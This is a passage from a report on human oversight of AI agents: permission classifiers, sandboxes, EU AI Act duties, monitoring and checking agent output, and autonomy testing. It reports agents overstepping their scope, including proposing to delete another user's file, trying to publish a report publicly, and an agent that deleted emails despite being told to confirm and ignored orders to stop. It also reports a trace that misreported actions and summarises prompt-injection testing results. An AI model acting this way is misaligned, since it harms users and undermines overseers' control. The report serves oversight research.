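Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

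Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers people's own projects and mistakes that agents really made. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, the reverse of the order in the percentages. Without the flagging rates, the field data can't show which mode causes less harm overall.

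Outside testers supplied further evidence, though Anthropic arranged the work. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier against synthetic attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to take control of agents through hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result. In the same tests, the check in OpenAI's Codex made a larger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

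### When nobody has stated the limits

Automated checks looked much less reliable in an independent test from November. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and clearing out old files. The checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the answer key permitted.

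In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting another person's file, and the check approved it. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and submitted the same actions again:

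| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The agents also behaved better when the scope was stated. In 384 runs repeating all the tasks, none proposed an action outside that scope. Stronger checking models did not reliably help without the added sentence, because even a better model can't apply a rule it hasn't been given.

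The benchmark leaves the limits vague on purpose, so these miss rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a hurried user's would be. Decisions also varied when repeated. In three trials, Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. Even so, a user who knows the rules can protect themselves better by writing them down once than by answering repeated approval prompts. For the expense claim, it might be enough to write, "Use only the receipts in this folder, change only October's draft, and send nothing."

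### Confinement and checks at OpenAI and Cursor

Confining an agent can make review unnecessary for most of its actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI combines confinement with review in Codex. The agent works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it.

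In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have prompted the user 720 times instead of three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't detect harmful actions inside the sandbox.

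A sandbox can give the agent limited network access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An employer could apply the same rule to websites, so that an expense agent can open the company portal but not a public file-sharing site. This would have mattered in a case Anthropic reports, where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site, but auto mode stopped it.

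The company behind the code editor Cursor has a similar check, also called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of the company's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, which can't be compared with the 7% because that figure counts chats. The figures suggest that people are interrupted less often, but they are limited evidence about safety because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many harmful actions the check misses.

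Nearly all this evidence comes from coding agents, which act mainly through typed commands. A command usually shows what it will do, but a click at a point on the screen could save a draft or submit it. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when agents cancelled jobs by number. Even with the rules stated, checks without access to earlier results missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, because the number alone didn't show whose job it was. With access to those results, the checks missed 4%.

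A check on a computer-using agent probably needs access to the screen, which also exposes the check to any instructions an attacker has put there. In Codex, requests to let the agent operate an application still go directly to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

### Reasons to keep a person's approval

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes than a person still can't take over every approval, because the employee is responsible for the claim and has information about it that the classifier lacks. But neither reason justifies prompts that nobody reads, since an employee who approves fifty actions by reflex takes the blame for decisions they never made.

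The law is another reason. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those intended for uses listed in the Act and some that are part of regulated products. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

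These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone them.

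An agent that only prepares its user's expenses probably falls outside the high-risk category, but a general-purpose agent might not. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is generally high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Adding an approval button would not change the classification either, because human involvement doesn't alter what a system is for, according to a summary of the draft by the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines are non-binding and still a draft.

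Defenders of automated checks can reply that people can oversee a system without approving each action, as long as they can intervene. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who defines oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule the machine's decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act largely supports this view, since it lists overriding and stopping the system but contains no general duty to approve every action. Only certain biometric identification systems need separate confirmation by two people before anyone acts on a match, and that rule has exceptions.

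This reply works for actions that the user can reverse, but the agent still needs approval before sending a message to a hotel. Walter also warns that human oversight does not solve every problem, since people do not always judge a machine's decisions well. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of over-reliance. The number of permission prompts is one such design choice.

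### Who should give approval

The person who started a task is not always the right one to approve an action. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These criteria also make sense for ordinary office work. An employee can approve a message about their own hotel bill, but has no authority to let an agent change a colleague's records, and may lack the training to judge a request for new access to the company's systems.

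The organisation can settle some of these questions in advance. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks a person for any approval that the organisation has made compulsory for a connected service. Under Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. Auto mode also blocks Claude by default from approving its own proposed changes to a software project, for the same reason that companies don't let employees approve their own expenses.

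For the October claim, the arrangements might look like this:

| Step | Arrangement | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Start the claim | Plan approval, with the permitted scope stated | The employee, once |
| Find receipts and match them to charges | Confinement to a receipts folder and a downloaded list of charges | The employee, by choosing the files |
| Write to the hotel | Listed action: a prompt for every message | The employee |
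| Separate business from private spending | No prompt; the employee makes the decision | The employee |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | Confinement to the agent's own draft file, with an automated check on anything outside it | The check; the employee for cases it refers back |
| Fill in the portal draft | Automated check that can see the page, with access to the portal only | The check; the employee for cases it refers back |
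| Submit the claim | Listed action, which the employee carries out | The employee, then whoever the company requires |

If the check sends nothing back to the employee, the employee approves a plan, answers one prompt about the hotel and submits the claim. The hotel prompt should show the recipient, the full message and any attachments, and approval should cover only that message. If the employee would give the same answer every month without reading the prompt, the designer should replace it with a narrow rule, such as letting the agent send a fixed request for a missing receipt to a known hotel address.

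## Watching a running agent and checking its finished work

Once the employee has agreed a plan and set the permissions, somebody still has to notice if the expense claim goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) explained why people find this hard in industrial plants, where automation left the human operator to monitor the system and to call for help or take over when it failed. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires understanding the process. People acquire both by doing the work, which the automation now does for them. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about her paper, quotes her point that physical skills deteriorate without use and suggests self-driving cars as a present-day example.

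Filling in an expense claim takes knowledge rather than manual skill. The employee has to remember, for example, to enter the hotel's final total, including taxes and fees. Someone who fills in a claim every month knows this, but after a year of leaving the job to an agent, they may no longer remember enough to tell whether a tidy form is correct. They also have little reason to check a reliable agent's work, because eleven good claims in a row suggest that the twelfth will be good too.

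### How people watch an agent at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on how people supervise agents. Published in February, it mainly covers Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it next stops.)

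Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt. The reasons for stopping also suggest that some interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes:

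| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing logins or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
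| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These are only the most common reasons, so it's unclear how many interruptions corrected a mistake. Even the largest group includes both corrections and cases where users were only adding information. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people catch, and it doesn't measure errors in the turns they didn't interrupt.

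Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became harder, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counts these stops as a form of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, so its questions don't replace a person checking its work.

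These figures may not apply to office work. Programmers can test and compare results before releasing them, and Anthropic expects supervision to change more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some new users may not have changed the setting. Anthropic has since made its automated check the default. The experienced users were also unusually active, because the figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by the date of publication had averaged about five a day. They may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction.

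Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving every step is least practical on complex tasks, where more can also go wrong.

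In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues in July and August 2025, developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, and those who did mostly skimmed. Most gave the agent small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait and read the output. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Another found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

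An agent's software could detect several of these signs and alert the employee when the agent repeats a search, runs for twice its usual time or opens an application that isn't in the plan. The employee could then focus on steps that are hard to undo.

### Supervising an agent on a deceptive website

An agent that fetches a missing receipt from a hotel's website may meet a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box for consent to share the user's data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervision protects people from such designs. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. The 22 participants, who didn't know what the study was about, each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

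The paper counts supervision as an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own results are less favourable. Supervised runs avoided the trick more often in 10 tasks, and everyone avoided it both ways in four. In the other two, people did better alone. These are six of the more revealing results:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| An extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% |
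| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could account for the drop in the last row. The large gains are more convincing, but they don't all come from human vigilance. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without supervision, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervised runs avoided those five, the last five rows of the table, least often, so people did worst where the agent left the decision to them.

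Participants also avoided some tricks by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This counted as a success even if they hadn't noticed the trick, but in real use the task would remain unfinished.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. The experiment itself may explain some of this, because participants watched recordings that they could pause or skip and that showed only what the agent opened. Still, showing the agent's reason and the main alternatives next to each choice would address both the switching and the guessing.

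### Stopping an agent in time

Noticing a problem helps only if the user can stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a failure with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes requests through messaging apps. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, and she had come to trust it. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her own inbox.

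Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders the agent to stop by instant message. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to her Mac mini instead. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Reports of the incident rest on Yue's own posts, and a single case can't show how often this happens. But it illustrates why a typed order is a poor emergency stop, since the agent has to read the message and act on it. A proper stop control works in the software around the model and cuts off its access to the mouse, files and accounts. As Yue's experience shows, it also has to work from wherever the user is.

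A user may reach even a working control too late. When an agent deletes two emails a second and the user needs 90 seconds to reach the computer, 180 emails are gone by then. If the software makes the agent pause after every 20 deletions, the loss stops at 20 however slowly the user reacts. Moving deleted emails to a folder from which they can be recovered would also help.

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop controls for four autonomous agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These products may have had controls that their makers didn't document publicly. A buyer should still ask, and a user can check by pressing stop, from a phone if necessary, while the agent is doing something harmless.

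Users also need enough information to know when to stop an agent. Only 10 of the 30 agents in the index showed their detailed actions and reasoning, and another six showed a summary of their reasoning without the detailed actions.

### Watching several agents at once

Long tasks leave the user waiting, so it is tempting to start several agents. Robotics researchers have a rough estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can supervise. Let *N* be how long the user can leave an agent alone and *A* how long each visit takes. Then

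number of agents = *N* / *A* + 1

If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one user can handle an estimated 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. While the first agent works, the user has time to spend three minutes on each of the other four before returning to it.

A user who supervises five agents and spends three minutes checking each one in every 15-minute cycle has no time for anything else. An employee who wants to spend half their time writing a report could supervise only two or three agents.

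The formula also leaves out the effort of switching between agents. If the employee needs an extra minute on each visit to remember what that agent was doing, *A* rises to four minutes and the estimate falls to four agents. With two extra minutes, it falls to about three.

Nor do agents take turns. In the example, each agent needs attention for three minutes in every 15, or 20% of the time. If those needs arise independently, the chance that at least one of the other four agents also needs attention at any given moment is

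1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

One of them then has to wait, or make a decision without the user.

*N* is also hard to measure for office work. A supervisor can often see that a robot needs help because it stops or wanders off course, but an agent may go on filling in a form long after choosing the wrong exchange rate. The user should therefore set *N* by how long a mistake could go unnoticed before it became expensive, which may be much shorter than the agent's usual run.

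The largest omission is checking the finished work. If each of the five agents completes a claim every 40 minutes and a proper check takes 10 minutes, the user would need 50 minutes of checking for every 40 minutes the agents run, plus time to answer questions.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants managed three tasks at once, having the agent answer the aquarium question, put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, and list tuna appetisers from a recipe site. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 were wrong. Nobody did the tasks one at a time, so we can't tell how many of these errors were due to divided attention. Participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did other things, but one said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened.

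### Reading the trace afterwards

A user who wasn't watching can read the trace, the record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Participants in that first study found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

A trace can also be wrong. In one pizza order, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two.

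In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways to shorten the trace. Participants judged whether each finished answer was correct.

| Summary of the trace | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| A text explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
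| A list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best, but each summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the questions were. The flowchart may have done worst because it shows the agent's steps most prominently, and people tended to accept wrong answers when the steps looked sensible.

The third study was a fairer test. The researchers combined the list with the full trace, highlighted the relevant passages and screenshots, and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. When they caught an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall, they judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace.

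The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain of two correct judgements came from right answers that they had mistakenly rejected with the old display. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

The display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have raised participants' confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. With only 12 people, the study can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction, but it still gives a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

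### Mistakes that pass the obvious checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined where checking fails. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a supplied test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in two. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

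Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it.

The recordings show how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied test alone | 6 |
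| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but whether they fixed the defect depended more on what they checked. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, and they fixed it in 26 of them. In the other 36 cases, they fixed it only twice. Better programmers may be better at both testing and repairing, so this gap may overstate how much a good test would help everyone.

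One task involved a program that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

Skill in the programming language also mattered, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, but the pattern fits the concern that people who delegate all their work may lose the ability to check it.

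Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks would therefore be a poor way for an employer to judge supervision.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but more of their checks could expose the defect. Practice may explain some of the improvement. For expenses, the result suggests showing the employee any errors the finance department found in last month's claim.

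A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that one success can restore misplaced trust.

The tasks were short, and some participants felt that little was at stake. The researchers also chose the defects, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of them, depending on the task. The 39% is therefore not a reliable general rate for catching agents' mistakes.

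### The shortcuts that experienced developers take

In interviews published in June 2026, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. All four save time, but they can fail in the ways seen in the experiments.

Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, which is reasonable only if the tests cover what matters. One developer said that people who stop reading the code must take full responsibility for the tests.

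A third shortcut was to skim the output for anything odd. The fourth was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, where the developer knew too little to disagree. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents make unrelated mistakes, but they may also make the same mistake, such as misreading an ambiguous receipt.

The developers took these shortcuts selectively. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. They also found that correcting an agent created more work, because it might change other parts of the code and they would have to review it all again. The interviews covered only 17 developers, so they show which shortcuts exist but not how common they are.

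### A routine for checking the expense claim

These findings suggest a more demanding way to check finished work:

1. Before opening the claim, write down what must be true of it, using the travel policy and your own memory of the month.
2. For each requirement, think of a mistake that would leave the claim looking normal.
3. Decide what evidence would expose that mistake, and what it should show if the claim is right.
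4. Look at that evidence in its original source, such as the receipt or the card statement.
5. Treat any mismatch as an error until you can explain it. After a correction, check the changed item again and anything that depends on it.

For October's claim, the employee's notes might look like this:

| Requirement | Mistake that would look normal | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers only what the employee finally paid | The agent claimed a hotel charge but missed the refund | Credits on the card statement, including early November |
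| Hotel costs include taxes and fees | The agent entered the room rate alone | The final total on the hotel's receipt |
| Each expense appears once | The agent entered a booking confirmation and a receipt for the same stay | The lines sorted by date and amount |
| Every expense is for business | A family meal looks like a client dinner | The employee's calendar |
| Each attachment supports its line | The attachment is a blank page or the wrong receipt | The attachment itself, opened from the portal |

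The first row works like the refund test in the programming study. If the hotel charged $180 and later refunded all of it, the claim should contain nothing for that stay. An employee who works this out beforehand can easily recognise a line for $180 as a mistake. Otherwise, the employee might see a matching receipt and accept it.

The employee should write the requirements before reading the agent's summary, because a summary directs attention to what the agent considered. One participant in the trace studies complained that citations lead people to follow the agent's path. A list of the agent's assumptions is still worth reading afterwards, as it may reveal a decision the employee hadn't thought of.

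None of these studies tested the whole routine. The third trace study gives a reason to doubt it, because adding a list of requirements to the display didn't help people catch more errors. However, that list was ready-made, and whether an item was ticked depended on what the agent had reported. The case for looking for evidence that would expose a particular mistake is stronger, since most failures in the programming study happened before anyone had produced such evidence.

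The routine takes longer than skimming, but random spot checks are weaker than they seem. Suppose a claim has 40 lines, two of them wrong, and the employee checks 10 lines at random. The chance of finding at least one of the errors is

1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 44%

The employee would do better to check every line where a mistake is costly or likely, such as hotel bills, refunds and foreign currency, and then check a few others at random to catch unexpected mistakes.

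How long an employee should spend checking depends on how well they catch errors. The earlier expense example assumed someone who catches nine errors in ten, which justified about 43 seconds of checking per entry. If they caught only 39%, as participants did with silent defects, it would justify only 19 seconds. A wrong category may be easier to spot than a silent defect in a program, but an employee who can't recognise the likely mistakes gains little from looking longer. They would be better off asking a colleague who knows the policy to check the few lines that matter most.

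## Testing the chosen level and changing it

Once an employer has chosen a level of autonomy for each step of the expense claim, it still has to test whether the agent works well enough at that level. A task-completion score isn't enough, because most benchmarks run the agent alone and don't show how much help it would need from its user, or whether it would stop for approval when it should. Lassiter and Bent nevertheless found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Sorting tasks by level helps only partly. *OS-MAP* (2025) sorts 416 computer tasks by how much of the work falls to the agent, but it has no tasks at the top level yet.

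### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help. The tester sets a required success rate and then works through these rounds:

1. The agent does the tasks alone. If it reaches the required rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user approves or refuses actions and supplies things like passwords (level 4).
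3. Next, the user also comments on plans and answers questions (level 3).
4. After that, the user shares the work (level 2) and finally directs it (level 1).

The tester stops at the first round in which the agent succeeds often enough. The user, who may be another AI system, logs every contribution, and the tester uses the log to assign the level. A tester can save time by starting at the level they expect, then trying less help if the agent passes or more if it fails.

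Suppose an employer tests an agent on 50 old expense claims and requires 95% success, so the agent must handle at least 48 correctly. The figures below are fictional.

| Round | What the employee does | Correct claims | Employee's time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Nothing | 36 (72%) | 0 minutes |
| Approvals | Signs in; allows or refuses messages and submission | 41 (82%) | 3 minutes |
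| Consultation | Also comments on the plan and answers questions | 48 (96%) | 9 minutes |
| Shared work | Would also sort and correct expenses | Not needed | – |

The agent passes with consultation, so it is at level 3. The log may be more useful than the level. If it shows that the last seven claims all depended on which dinners were for business, the employee could sort the dinners first and let the agent handle the rest of the claim at level 4.

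Fifty claims are too few for a precise result. An agent that gets 90% of claims right in the long run would pass this round about 11% of the time, and one that gets exactly 95% right would fail it 46% of the time. Rare errors are even harder to detect. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one claim in 200, there is a 78% chance that the test will contain no such mistakes. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend preventing such errors with a separate mechanism that works regardless of the model's reliability. For expense claims, the employer could withhold the agent's permission to submit them.

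The success rate also doesn't measure the time the user spends helping the agent. If the employee could file a claim by hand in 12 minutes, spending nine minutes on help saves only three.

Finally, the test finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which may be less than the employer wants. A strong agent could reach level 5 on these claims even though the employee still has to vouch for each one. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil handles this in two steps. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit, and then lower its permitted level until the risk is acceptable. Two of the company's agents run one level below their limit. One of them could repair gaps in drilling data unsupervised, but a person approves consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other systems. The paper leaves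 measuring the results of this approach to future work.

### Inspecting the code

A tester can also estimate an agent's autonomy from its code, without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten applications built with AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for AI agents. It gives each a low, middle or high score on five attributes: the actions available to the agent, the environment it runs in, how its parts interact, when it consults a person, and how well people can monitor it. Many of the scores come from settings, such as the AutoGen setting that controls whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only before it finishes.

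Inspection takes few resources and can't cause an accident. It also exposes risky choices by developers. For example, AutoGen runs code inside a protected container by default, but one application consistently overrode that setting. The three raters agreed fairly well overall (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but only weakly on which actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools.

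A tester can see from the code that an expense agent must ask before it submits, but not whether the employee reads the request. Cihon and colleagues add that it isn't obvious whether an agent that asks after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every click. Inspection is therefore a good first check before an assisted evaluation, if the tester has access to the code.

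### Benchmarks that include a person

Several recent benchmarks score the agent and its user together. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on 397 tasks, first alone and then with a simulated user as an equal partner. The partner raised the average success rate by 8.4 percentage points. The benchmark also reports a rescue rate, the share of tasks the agent failed alone but completed with help.

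A rescue rate doesn't count the tasks that an agent can complete alone but fails with help. On 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 had a rescue rate of 7.7%, yet its success rate fell from 16.1% to 9.7% with help. These figures imply that help rescued two failed tasks but caused the model to fail four of the five it had completed alone. In another test, on coding and research tasks, the simulated user also volunteered information at a fixed moment. This rescued 27 tasks and caused 13 others to fail. An assisted evaluation should therefore also record the successes lost when help is added.

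The test result also depends on who helps the agent. When Wu and colleagues changed only the simulated user's manner, success on the coding tasks varied by up to 21.8 points. An employer that tests an agent with its most experienced claimant may overestimate how well the agent will do with everyone else.

Other benchmarks count requests for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) scores agents by combining the share of their questions that address a real gap in the information with the share of gaps they resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. Models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask.

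*JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) divides the improvement in an agent's score by the number of times an intermediary program asks a simulated user for a decision. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the intermediary, Claude Opus 4.8's average score on single-agent tasks rose from 59.0 to 83.1 out of 100 with 0.7 requests per task, a gain of about 34 points per request. This measure can favour intermediaries that ask too little. On projects with several agents, DeepSeek V4-Pro as the intermediary raised the score by 41 points per request, compared with 28 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its overall improvement was less than half as large.

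There is less evidence from tests with real people. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people worked with an agent in 25 attempts to reproduce the computations in research papers. The agent finished 19 without help beyond the initial setup. When an agent and a person working without one met the same kind of obstacle, the agent recovered better in 11 cases and they tied in 22. The person recovered better in the other six, so even an agent that seldom needs help can get stuck where a person wouldn't.

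### Autonomy certificates

Buyers can't repeat all these tests for every product. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions, tools and environment. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company could issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level, and the issuer would run private tests before deciding whether to grant the certificate.

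Assisted evaluation can't supply all of this evidence. It shows how much help an agent needs, whereas a level 3 certificate requires proof that the agent consults its user even when it could succeed alone.

A certificate would lapse when the agent's specifications or environment changed, and the developer would have to renew it. A developer that updates its product every week could be renewing constantly. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates, but it is hard to know which updates are minor. For example, changing the software around the model can alter how often an agent asks questions as much as changing the model itself can.

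Another objection is that one product can span several levels. A buyer would learn little about how the product handles an ordinary request from a certificate for its highest level, while a separate certificate for each use would be expensive. Users can also change the settings after the test. A certificate would be more reliable if it covered one named configuration and the software stopped users from raising the level above the certified one. That could work for an agent that only files expenses, but it would work much less well for a general-purpose agent that can use any website.

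### What to log

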